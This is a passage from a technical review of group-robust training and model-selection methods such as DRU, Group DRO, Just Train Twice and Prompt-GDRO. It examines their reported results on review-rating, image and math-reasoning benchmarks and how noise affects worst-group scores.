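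A large multiplier can also lead the model to memorise a few rare examples. When Fodeh and colleagues raised weight decay, a form of $\ell_2$ penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1, validation loss fell for all nine Codes, and the gap between the highest and lowest loss narrowed from 0.12 to 0.08.

### Keeping the weights near uniform

A simpler way to stop the weights from concentrating is to penalise their distance from equal weights, as the tilted objective does. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* tests this on a model that learns from speech without transcripts. The model predicts codes for hidden stretches of audio, and a random *codebook* determines the code for each stretch. The experiment treats four codebooks as the groups. Each is a prediction task on the same recordings rather than a subset of the data, so the results provide little evidence about rare groups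 of people. But the experiment is one of the few that directly compare a hard objective with softened versions.

A larger $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the hard objective. After pre-training, the model learned to transcribe five languages. The average share of words it got wrong was:

| Training | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.9% |
| Hard, $\lambda = 0$ | 9.1% |
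| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.6% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 8.4% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 8.6% |

The hard objective did slightly worse than equal weights, and all three softened versions did better. A snapshot of the weights suggests why. In the hard run, one codebook had all the weight when its loss was 3.35 and the next-highest was 3.31, a gap too small to justify ignoring the other three tasks. In a softened run, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 received weights between 0.23 and 0.28. Those weights are close to equal, so it is a little surprising that the softened versions improved on equal weights by half a point.

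### Groups that change during training

A reviewer or a hospital stays in the same group throughout training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes Prompt-GDRO, a method that groups examples by the model's current success on them, so examples move between groups.

The task is to train a language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them. The baseline, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average for the same problem. GRPO treats all problems alike, whereas Prompt-GDRO sorts them into ten bins by a running estimate of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. Each bin spans 10 percentage points, starting with problems whose pass@8 is below 10%.

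Each bin's score $S_b$ is a smoothed average of the training loss on its problems, with the newest batch counting for 12%. The method divides by the bin's share of the batch so that common bins do not dominate. It then multiplies the update from each problem by $e^{0.65 S_b}$, up to a maximum of 15. Apart from that limit, the relative weights are those of a softmax, which corresponds to minimising a log-sum-exp of the bin losses.

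Moving problems between groups during training adds noise to their weights. If the estimate of pass@8 covers the last ten attempts, a single result can shift it by 0.1, the width of a bin, and the problem's weight then changes even though the model has hardly changed. This noise shows up as frequent moves back and forth between neighbouring bins. Prompt-GDRO reduces these moves by moving a problem only when its estimate has crossed the boundary by a set margin.

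The worst bin's pass@8 stays below 10% by definition, because problems leave the bin as soon as the model starts to solve them. The number of problems left in the bin is therefore a better measure of progress. At the end of training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters still had about 45% of the problems in that bin, while one with 8 billion had almost none.

Prompt-GDRO improved pass@8 by 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (relative gains of 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0%), measured at the best checkpoint of each run. These are large gains for a change in weights. The baseline gives every problem the same weight, so the comparison shows that this kind of reweighting can help, but not whether the gains came from softening the worst-case objective. A second method, Rollout-GDRO, had relative gains of 9% to 11% without changing the weights. It has the model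 write more answers to problems in some bins and fewer in others, with the same average number per problem.

A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark compares the two objectives more directly. The first-attempt success rate in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of Group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The earlier form concentrated its weights on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept about 24 active. This is consistent with softer weights helping, but the two Group DRO methods also estimate difficulty differently, and the gap between them is only 1.9 points.

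It is also doubtful that Prompt-GDRO trains on the weakest groups. In the main experiment, the weight moved towards problems with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%. The likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so every answer scores zero when all are wrong, just as when all are right. A problem the model always fails therefore adds almost nothing to the loss that sets the weights. This may be sensible, since such a problem gives the model no correct answer to imitate. But the objective is then a soft maximum over a training signal, and a group with a high value of that signal doesn't necessarily have a high error rate.

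### What to monitor

Three numbers catch most of these failures early, and a training run already contains the data for them. One is the *effective number of groups*,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_g q_g^2},$$

with the weights scaled to sum to one. It equals the number of groups when all weights are equal, $k$ for a top-k average, and 1 when a single group has everything. In the speech experiment it was 3.98 out of 4 in the softened snapshot and 1 in the hard one. For DRU with 1,252 equally large reviewers, ranking by place and a cutoff of 10, it is about 1,243. (Fodeh and colleagues use a version based on entropy, which gives about 6.4 of the nine Codes for their default run.) A value that falls quickly towards 1 calls for a smaller weight update or a penalty. If it stays near the total, the method is doing little beyond ERM.

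*Rank turnover* is the share of the $k$ weakest groups that were not among the $k$ weakest an epoch earlier. If all $m$ groups were ranked at random each epoch, the expected turnover would be $1 - k/m$, or 90% for the weakest 125 of 1,252 reviewers. Turnover near that level means the weights follow noise, and smoothing or larger groups would help. Low turnover means the same groups stay weak, though it does not show whether they can improve.

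The third number is the difference between training and validation accuracy in each group. This made-up five-group run shows why it is worth reporting with the other two. Places run from the lowest training accuracy to the highest.

| Group | Weight | Place, epoch 3 | Place, epoch 4 | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 4 | 97% | 61% | 36 |
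| B | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 88% | 84% | 4 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 3 | 93% | 90% | 3 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 91% | 89% | 2 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 98% | 96% | 2 |

The squared weights add up to 0.285, so the effective number of groups is 3.5, which looks healthy. One of the two weakest groups has changed since the last epoch, but this 50% turnover is close to the 60% expected by chance with so few groups, so it is not very informative alone. The gap between results on training and new examples explains the change. Group A left the bottom of the list because the model memorised its training examples, and it is still by far the worst group on new ones. DRU would now cut group A's weight, which would not help. A smaller weight update would not help either, but a stronger penalty or an earlier stop might.

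The gap is reliable only if there is enough validation data. With 75 validation examples and an accuracy of about 72%, one standard error is 5 points. If the groups were that small, chance could easily explain the gaps for groups B to E, but not the gap for group A.

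## Choosing a model from validation groups

A training run produces a candidate model at every epoch, and developers usually try several settings. Training loss falls towards zero as a network memorises its data, so developers compare the candidates on validation examples, which the model has not trained on. They use the validation score to choose hyperparameters, such as the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty or DRU's cutoff, and to decide when to stop training.

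The hyperparameter and the stopping epoch can be chosen using different scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows common practice and uses worst-group validation accuracy for both. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses it only for the hyperparameter and picks the epoch with the lowest mean loss. The weak groups then have little influence on when training stops, which is a drawback because early stopping made Group DRO work on MultiNLI.

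### Just Train Twice and its validation score

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), the two-stage method that inspired DRU, shows how much the score can matter. It trains a first model by ERM for $T$ epochs, then trains a second model on data in which each example the first one got wrong appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once. Neither stage uses group labels. The method relies on the first model's mistakes falling mostly in the weak groups. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of its mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

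Choosing $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings does require group labels, on the validation set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned three such methods twice, once for average and once for worst-group validation accuracy. The worst-group accuracies on test data, in per cent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
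|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR over examples | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

ERM tuned for the worst group reached 72.6% and 47.2%, beating all three methods tuned for the average. The choice of validation score mattered more here than the training method. Tuning for the average typically led to a weaker penalty and longer training, and networks memorise small groups under these conditions.

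A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose a checkpoint. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that ignore groups in training. If the validation set has no group labels either, *Change is Hard* (2023) uses the accuracy of the worst class instead.

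The labelled validation set can be small when there are only four groups. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% when Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues refreshed the list of mistakes every 10 epochs while training the second model, and 88.6% when they refreshed it every 50. This result is relevant to DRU, which refreshes its weights every epoch, though for whole groups instead of single examples.

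### DCG as a validation score

Worst-group accuracy is the usual choice with four groups. For data with hundreds of users, Liu and colleagues propose scoring a model by the discounted cumulative gain of its $k$ worst validation groups:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L_{(i)}(\theta)}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $L_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest group loss, so a lower score is better. Take the error rate as the loss, and suppose that models R and S both misclassify 88% of their worst reviewer's reviews. R's next two error rates are 60% and 55%, and S's are 72% and 70%. With $k=3$, the scores are

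$$\text{R: } 0.88 + \frac{0.60}{1.585} + \frac{0.55}{2} = 1.53, \qquad \text{S: } 0.88 + \frac{0.72}{1.585} + \frac{0.70}{2} = 1.68.$$

Worst-group accuracy cannot separate the two models, but DCG prefers R.

The percentile version replaces the $i$-th worst group with the group at a given percentile. In the experiments, qDCG@10 adds up the losses of 11 groups, from percentile 0 (the worst) to percentile 10. The group version, gDCG@10, adds up the losses of all groups in the worst 10%, which is about 133 of the 1,334 validation users on Amazon. The worst user gets 21% of the total weight in qDCG@10 but only 4% in gDCG@10, so the percentile version depends much more on that user, even though both versions cover the same tenth of the users.

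### How far chance moves the minimum

Each Amazon validation user has 75 reviews, so one review moves a user's accuracy by 1.33 points. Suppose that the model is equally good for all 1,334 users, with a true accuracy of 72%. The standard error of one user's measured accuracy is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{75}} = 0.052,$$

or about 5 points. A given user has a chance of about 0.00101 of getting 41 or fewer correct predictions. Among 1,334 users, the expected number of such users is 1.35, and the chance of having none is about $e^{-1.35} = 0.26$. In about three samples out of four, then, the lowest measured accuracy is 41/75 = 54.7% or less, although nobody's true accuracy is below 72%.

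Other scores vary much less from sample to sample in this example:

| Score | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 72% | 0.1 points |
| Mean of the weakest tenth | 63% | 0.3 points |
| Minimum | 54% | 2.0 points |

The minimum is about seven times as noisy as the mean of the weakest tenth. The extra noise alone does not make it the worse score, because models may also differ more in their minimum than in that mean. Part of the noise also cancels when all models are compared on the same reviews.

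The expected minimum also depends on the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) gives it for $n$ equally good groups as approximately $\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, where $\mu$ is the true accuracy and $\sigma$ the standard error. For 1,334 users this gives 52%, which is a little too low because of the approximation. The minimum keeps falling as the number of groups grows, even if the model is no worse, so minimums from evaluations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

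Real users do differ. ERM's accuracy on its worst Amazon validation user was about 5%, far too low to be due to chance. But the minimum can still change a lot with new users. On Yelp reviews, ERM's worst-user accuracy was 34.0% in validation and 18.0% in the test, while the average fell by only 1.5 points.

Because accuracies move in steps, models can also tie on the minimum. In the experiment described below, six of the 16 models had the same worst-group accuracy, and seven had the same 10th-percentile accuracy. A percentile is less noisy than a minimum, but it still produces ties because small differences between models often leave it unchanged. In the example of equally good users, the 10th-percentile user gets exactly 49 of 75 predictions right in more than 99% of samples. Models rarely tie on DCG because it adds up many losses.

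Averaging over a tail also reduces the number of examples needed for testing. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies how many randomly drawn examples it takes to detect that some group differs from the average. Testing for the worst gap takes a number of examples proportional to the number of groups, while a CVaR version takes a number that grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 multiplies the first requirement by 100 and the upper limit on the second by 10. However, the CVaR test may miss a problem confined to very few groups.

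### Ranking sixteen models on new users

Liu and colleagues tested whether DCG predicts how well models will do on new users. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict star ratings, using Just Train Twice with four values of $T$ and four of $\lambda$. This gave 16 models per dataset. They ranked the models by each of seven scores on validation users who were not in the training data. They then compared each ranking with the models' ranking by worst-group accuracy on a separate set of unseen test users.

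They report the Euclidean distance $d$ between the two lists of ranks. If there are no ties, this converts to Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{d^2}{680} \quad \text{for } n = 16.$$

For worst-group accuracy on Amazon, $d$ is 27.0 and $\rho$ is about −0.07. The full set of converted results is:

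| Validation score | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | −0.07 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Average accuracy | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 10th-percentile accuracy | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| gDCG@10 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| gDCG@50 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| qDCG@10 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| qDCG@50 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

These values are approximate, especially for the scores with many ties. Without ties, a distance of 27.0 would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the reported similarity for worst-group accuracy on Amazon is 0.72.

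Worst-group accuracy on validation users was not a particularly good predictor of the same measure on test users. qDCG@10 predicted it better on all three datasets, so the result does not depend on choosing a different cutoff for each dataset. This gives some support to scoring several weak groups rather than only the worst one.

The evidence for DCG is still limited. The advantage of qDCG@10 over worst-group accuracy is only about 0.08 on both IMDB and Yelp, while the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.26 with 16 models. The 0.46 difference on Amazon is stronger evidence, but it comes from one set of 16 models, all trained by the same method. On Yelp, the plain average did better than worst-group accuracy and slightly better than qDCG@10.

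The best cutoff also varies by dataset, from 10 on Amazon and IMDB to 50 on Yelp. Using 50 on Amazon would have lowered the correlation from 0.39 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose the cutoff, and a developer who picks it after seeing the test users is selecting on the test data.

The target of the comparison is itself the minimum of a set of noisy accuracies. If chance largely determines how the models rank on Amazon's test users, no validation score can predict that ranking well. Also using the mean accuracy of the weakest tenth of test users as a target would show whether DCG finds better models or is only less affected by noise in the target.

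### Evidence from other selection experiments

Mussard and colleagues compared selection scores on the models' final accuracy instead of their order. They redrew photographs in different artistic styles, which let them control the number of groups. They trained with balanced subsampling and tuned the settings on average accuracy, worst-group accuracy or the mean accuracy of the three worst groups. With 64 groups (eight classes in eight styles), the worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, were:

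| Dataset | Tuned on average | Tuned on worst group | Tuned on three worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Birds | 85.3 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| Plants | 64.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Aerial images | 56.9 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Textures | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The three-group score beat worst-group accuracy on five of the six datasets and averaged 4.0 points better across all six. Only the gains on birds and plants are clearly larger than the noise. Even the plain average beat worst-group accuracy on four datasets. With 16 groups, the three-group score did better on three datasets and worse on three, so its advantage may depend on having many groups.

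Part of the gain may come from the search for settings, which used earlier scores to choose what to try next. A worst-group accuracy that is nearly always zero provides little information for that choice. The experiment supports averaging over weak groups as a way to reduce noise, but it does not test whether averaging helps with unseen groups, because all the test groups also appeared in training.

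Picking the best of many noisy scores adds another error. Suppose 16 models are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 2 points. The one with the highest score will look about 3.5 points better than it is. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured this effect for prompts, the written instructions for a language model. On toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points over the original prompt, less than the 2.7 points expected from chance alone.

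Scoring the worst group instead of the whole test set roughly tripled the gain expected by chance on all three benchmarks. Splitting the same MultiNLI examples into ten random groups eliminated all 17 significant gains, although the predictions had not changed.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. Accuracy on German fell slightly and German became the worst language, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

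A less noisy score still leads to the wrong choice if the best model on the validation data is not the best on the new data. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained the same 48 configurations for several tasks in biology and compared how the models ranked in validation and in deployment. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting molecular properties, but 0.01 and −0.10 for two protein tasks, a mismatch that more validation data of the same kind would not fix.

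A score may also correlate well over all candidates mostly because it identifies the bad ones. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) examined scores for adapting medical image classifiers to new data without labels. Among the ten highest-scoring checkpoints of each algorithm, the correlation between score and true accuracy was −0.04. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared near-best checkpoints on three image benchmarks. Accuracy on the training domains had correlations of only −0.05 to 0.14 with accuracy on new domains. A score that combines loss and calibration error had a correlation of 0.51 with its own value on new domains on one benchmark, but only 0.09 and 0.11 on the other two. Neither study tested DCG, but both suggest that the correlations for the 16 language models may overstate how well any score picks the best one.

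### A procedure for selection

The following procedure suits data with many groups.

1. **Match the validation groups to the intended use.** If the model will serve new users, keep some users entirely out of training and divide them between validation and test.
2. **Fix the score and cutoff before comparing the final candidates.** The simplest way is to choose the fraction of groups that matters, such as the weakest tenth, from the purpose of the model. Alternatively, train a few pilot models, split the validation users at random into halves, and check which cutoff on one half best predicts the target score on the other. Repeat this over many splits, then keep the cutoff fixed.
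3. **Record several scores for every candidate.** These should include the average, the 10th percentile, the mean of the weakest tenth, the chosen DCG and the minimum, along with each group's size. Save the individual predictions too, since the later steps need them.
4. **Average over training seeds and set a rule for ties.** *Rank2Replace* (2026) picks the setting with the best mean validation score across seeds and breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates. Breaking them by average accuracy would make more use of the data.
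5. **Bootstrap the differences between candidates.** The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data with replacement and recomputing the score many times. Use the same draws for every candidate.
6. **Allow for having picked the best.** Subtract each candidate's observed gain over a baseline such as ERM from its bootstrap gains, and note the largest result in each redraw. If the observed best gain is below the 95th percentile of these maxima, chance is a reasonable explanation for it.

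For unseen users, step 5 redraws whole users with all their reviews, because each user's measured accuracy already contains the noise from having few reviews. For fixed groups that will recur, it keeps every group and redraws the examples within it. Marchenko and Somov do this separately for each class, with 4,000 redraws.

Redrawing examples distorts the level of a score, because it adds more noise to data that is already noisy. In the example of equally good users, it would lower the typical minimum from 54% to roughly 45%. The distortion can be serious for another score, the variance of accuracy between groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with the same true accuracy in every group, and the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance in 1,000 trials. Differences between two candidates are more reliable,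 since much of the distortion affects both.

Redrawing whole groups fails for the minimum in a different way. With $n$ groups, the worst one appears in a redraw with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 63% when $n$ is large. The bootstrap minimum therefore usually equals the observed minimum and can never be lower. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses the same calculation to prove that the ordinary bootstrap fails for a sample maximum. Drawing fewer than $n$ groups can solve the problem, and *moonboot* (2024) provides software for this, but the user must choose how many to draw. It is usually simpler to rank candidates by a tail average or DCG and use the minimum only to flag groups that need more data or a closer look.

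## Rank weighting tested on unseen reviewers

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested DRU by fine-tuning DistilBERT to predict star ratings and measuring its accuracy on reviewers who were not in the training data. The best version of DRU averaged 21.6% accuracy for the worst reviewer across three datasets, compared with 15.3% for Group DRO. This is the main direct evidence for training with rank weights instead of the hard objective, but much of the difference could be due to chance.

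### How the datasets separate old and new reviewers

All three datasets consist of reviews rated one to five stars, and each user is a group. The Amazon data come from *WILDS* and include 245,502 training reviews from 1,252 users. The validation and test sets each contain 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other users. Koh and colleagues assigned users to these sets at random, so the new users differ from the training users only by chance.

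For the film reviews from IMDB, Liu and colleagues deliberately created a larger difference. They used DistilBERT, before any fine-tuning, to turn each review into a list of numbers, then averaged the lists for each user. Users who write about similar things in a similar way should have similar averages. A clustering algorithm then split the users into two clusters. They took the 666 training users from one cluster, chosen at random, and randomly divided the other into 561 validation users and 560 test users. These new users have at least 25 reviews each and 77 on average.

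Liu and colleagues also split the Yelp users by cluster because, when Koh and colleagues split them at random, accuracy was no lower on new users than on old ones. Liu and colleagues made six clusters and kept the two farthest apart, one for the 500 training users and the other for the validation and test users. The validation and test sets each have about 520 users, with 100 reviews per user.

The ERM model's accuracy shows how much harder the new users are. The "seen" columns cover new reviews by users in the training set.

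| Dataset | Average, seen | Average, unseen | 10th percentile, seen | 10th percentile, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 71.9 | 57.3 | 53.3 |
| Yelp | 64.0 | 63.0 | 55.9 | 52.0 |
| IMDB | 65.4 | 63.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |

The clustering did not produce a severe shift. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 point on Yelp and 2.2 on IMDB, less than the 2.8 points on Amazon, which had no deliberate shift. The validation users also come from the same cluster as the test users. This makes selecting a model easier than it would be in practice, because a developer launching a model for a new population often has no labelled reviews from it.

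### Results on the reviews

Liu and colleagues compared ten training methods. Two of them are the "worst-only" rules, which upweight only the previous epoch's worst group, and four are the versions of DRU. A further rule multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by the same constant and ignores the groups. The accuracies for the worst test user, in per cent, were:

| Training method | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB | Mean |
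|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Group DRO | 8.0 | 27.0 | 10.8 | 15.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 9.3 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Constant factor, misclassified | 14.7 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Worst-only, all examples | 12.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 18.2 |
| Worst-only, misclassified | 17.3 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| DRU by percentile, all examples | 17.3 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| DRU by percentile, misclassified | 18.7 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 21.6 |
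| DRU by place, all examples | 17.3 | 24.0 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| DRU by place, misclassified | 14.7 | 27.0 | 15.0 | 18.9 |

Percentile DRU on misclassified examples has the highest mean, and Liu and colleagues call it the best method on this measure. It leads on Amazon and IMDB, but on Yelp it is 6 points behind Group DRO and DRU by place on misclassified examples, which tie for first. That version of DRU is the weakest of the four on Amazon and IMDB, so a developer could not have known from one dataset which version to use on the next.

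DRU's best mean also has an advantage because it was picked after the test from four versions, while there were only two worst-only rules to pick from. Across all versions, the average is 20.2% for DRU and 19.1% for the worst-only rules, a difference of about one point.

Average and 10th-percentile accuracy for the main methods were:

| Training method | Amazon, average | Amazon, 10th | Yelp, average | Yelp, 10th | IMDB, average | IMDB, 10th |
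|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.9 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 63.2 | 42.9 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 49.0 | 61.0 | 42.0 |
| Worst-only, misclassified | 70.2 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 53.0 | 63.3 | 43.8 |
| DRU by percentile, misclassified | 70.1 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 43.3 |
| DRU by percentile, all examples | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.6 | 53.0 | 64.1 | 45.8 |

DRU did best on the worst user, but at the 10th percentile it only matched ERM on two datasets and beat it by 0.4 points on the third. This is a little odd for a method meant to help many weak groups at once. DRU also had lower average accuracy than ERM on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues write that it improves the worst group without a perceptible sacrifice of average accuracy, but the loss of 1.8 points on Amazon amounts to about 1,800 more wrong predictions on the test set. When Koh and colleagues repeated ERM training on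 these data with different random seeds, the average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points.

Percentile DRU on all examples has the best 10th-percentile accuracy on every dataset, though it ties with one other method on Amazon and three others on Yelp. It has a clear lead only on IMDB, where it is 1.7 points ahead of the next method. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 10th percentile may be the more reasonable target for real reviews, because noise or fake reviews can strongly affect a single user. On Amazon, all ten methods scored either 53.3% or 54.7%, which is 40 or 41 correct predictions out of 75. The three ERM runs of Koh and colleagues had a mean of 53.8% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Two runs at 53.3% and one at 54.7% would give exactly those figures, so repeating ERM can apparently produce the full range of results that Liu and colleagues report on Amazon.

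Another of their measures uses every user's accuracy and so should be steadier. It divides the mean accuracy over users by its standard error, and rises when users' accuracies are closer together. Converted back into standard deviations between users, in percentage points, the results are:

| Training method | Amazon | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.3 | 8.8 | 16.0 |
| Worst-only, misclassified | 13.8 | 8.1 | 15.5 |
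| DRU by percentile, misclassified | 13.2 | 8.4 | 14.5 |

DRU narrowed the spread a little on each dataset, and by more than the worst-only rule on two of them. This is probably the best evidence for DRU in the experiments on real reviews. But a narrower spread is not always an improvement. On Amazon, the average fell while the 10th percentile did not change, so some of the narrowing must have come from lower accuracy for stronger users.

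### A lead of one review

On Amazon, percentile DRU scores 18.7% and the better worst-only rule scores 17.3%, a difference of one correct prediction (14 against 13) for a single user. On IMDB, scores such as 17.5% and 22.5% suggest that the worst user has about 40 reviews, so percentile DRU's lead there would be three correct predictions.

Scores like these can change from run to run, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made. Every worst-user score corresponds to a whole number of reviews, out of 75 on Amazon and out of 100 on Yelp. Averages over several runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so each score probably comes from one run.

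The validation users provide a partial check on the test results, since on each dataset the two groups are random halves of the same population. Some rankings reverse between them, so those rankings are little evidence of which method is better. On Amazon, the method that won on the test users got 6.7% on the worst validation user, while three others got 8.0%. Choosing by validation score would have meant picking one of those three, which reached only 14.7% or 17.3% on the test users. On Yelp, Group DRO was 3 points behind ERM in validation (31.0% against 34.0%) but 9 points ahead in the test. On IMDB, the misclassified version of the worst-only rule led the other version by 2.4 points in validation and trailed it by 5.0 in the test.

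Confirming a true difference of one review in 75 would take many runs. There is no published figure for how much the worst Amazon user's accuracy varies between runs, but for the worst group in the toxic-comment data, Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five ERM runs. If the Amazon score varied as much, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would then require more than 100 runs of each method.

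### Is worst-only upweighting a fair opponent?

The worst-only rules represent the hard approach in this comparison, but their largest factor, 5, gives the worst of 1,252 users only about 0.4% of the total weight. Upweighting only the misclassified reviews gives that user even less weight. The factor would have to be about 1,250 for the worst user to have half of the total.

The misclassified version changes the objective only slightly, but it scored 17.3% on the worst Amazon user, 5.3 points above ERM, and its average accuracy was 1.7 points lower than ERM's. When the rule upweighted all of the worst user's reviews, the score stayed at ERM's 12.0% and average accuracy rose slightly. This suggests that the extra weight did not cause the differences, because giving the same kind of user more weight should have had at least as much effect.

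The other Amazon results support the same conclusion. Four runs had an average accuracy of 70.1% or 70.2% and scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on the worst user. They used the misclassified worst-only rule and three versions of DRU, whose weights have little in common. The five runs with averages of 71.0% or more all scored 14.7% or less on the worst user. Group DRO fits neither set, with an average of 70.0% and a worst-user accuracy of 8.0%. The differences between the runs may therefore come from something other than the weighting rule, possibly the epoch at which early stopping ended each run.

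Some independent evidence suggests that the stopping point can matter this much. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on census data and on features of celebrity photographs, with 50 runs per setting. They measured the gap between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. The gap varied widely between runs that differed only in the order of the training data, while the overall score barely changed. It also varied from one epoch to the next within a run, because the most recent updates strongly affected the smaller group. When they fixed the data order and changed only the starting parameters, the gaps in different runs rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. DistilBERT is a different kind of model and trains for far fewer epochs, so the size of the effect may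 differ.

In DRU's favour, none of the six rules that upweight weak groups did worse than ERM on the worst user of any dataset, and most did better. But all six comparisons on a dataset use the same ERM run, so an unusually low score in that run would make all six rules look better than they are.

### Tuning and the significance test

Group DRO is closer to the hard objective than the worst-only rules are, but Liu and colleagues tuned it less than DRU or Just Train Twice. They tried four cutoffs for each version of DRU, or 16 combinations in all, and nine settings for Just Train Twice, but kept Group DRO's step size at 0.01. Koh and colleagues had used that value in *WILDS* because it was the default, without comparing it with others, although Liu and colleagues call it the best practice reported there.

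The right step size can be different. *FairPO* (2025), which proposes a fairness method for multi-label tasks, tried four step sizes for its Group DRO baseline and settled on 0.05. Other settings matter too. In experiments with *Rank2Replace*, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased Group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points at one learning rate and reduced it by 9.0 points at another. Tuning can therefore change Group DRO's results by as much as the 6.3 points that separate the two methods here, but these tasks differ from review ratings, so the figures do not show that Group DRO would have beaten DRU with better tuning.

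It is also unclear how Liu and colleagues chose the cutoff and the other settings for the real datasets. They used the percentile version of DCG for their artificial data, but they state no rule for the reviews.

However, they report that percentile DRU's lead on the worst group is statistically significant under a "bootstrapped t-test", without explaining what the test resamples. If it resamples users or reviews for models that are already trained, it measures variation from the choice of test data but not from retraining the models, which is the main doubt. The bootstrap also works badly for a minimum, as described in the previous section. And if the t-test treated the resamples as independent observations, enough of them would make even a trivial difference significant.

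A cruder test treats the three datasets as the observations. Percentile DRU's leads over the better worst-only rule are 1.3, −4.0 and 7.5 points, an average of 1.6 with a standard error of 3.3. Its average lead over Group DRO is 6.3 points with a standard error of 6.2. Neither average is close to significant, though three datasets are too few to rule out a real advantage.

### Artificial groups

The results on artificial data favour DRU more consistently. Here Liu and colleagues generated 1,000 training groups, 500 validation groups and 500 test groups, with 75 examples each, and trained a three-layer network. They built each example as follows:

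1. Draw two numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This is the signal that all groups share.
2. For some groups, add a signal of the group's own. It comes from one of four normal distributions, whose means are 0.25 or −0.25 in each number, and is multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1 that is fixed for the group.
3. Add the two numbers, take the sine of the sum and add some noise. The label is 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise.

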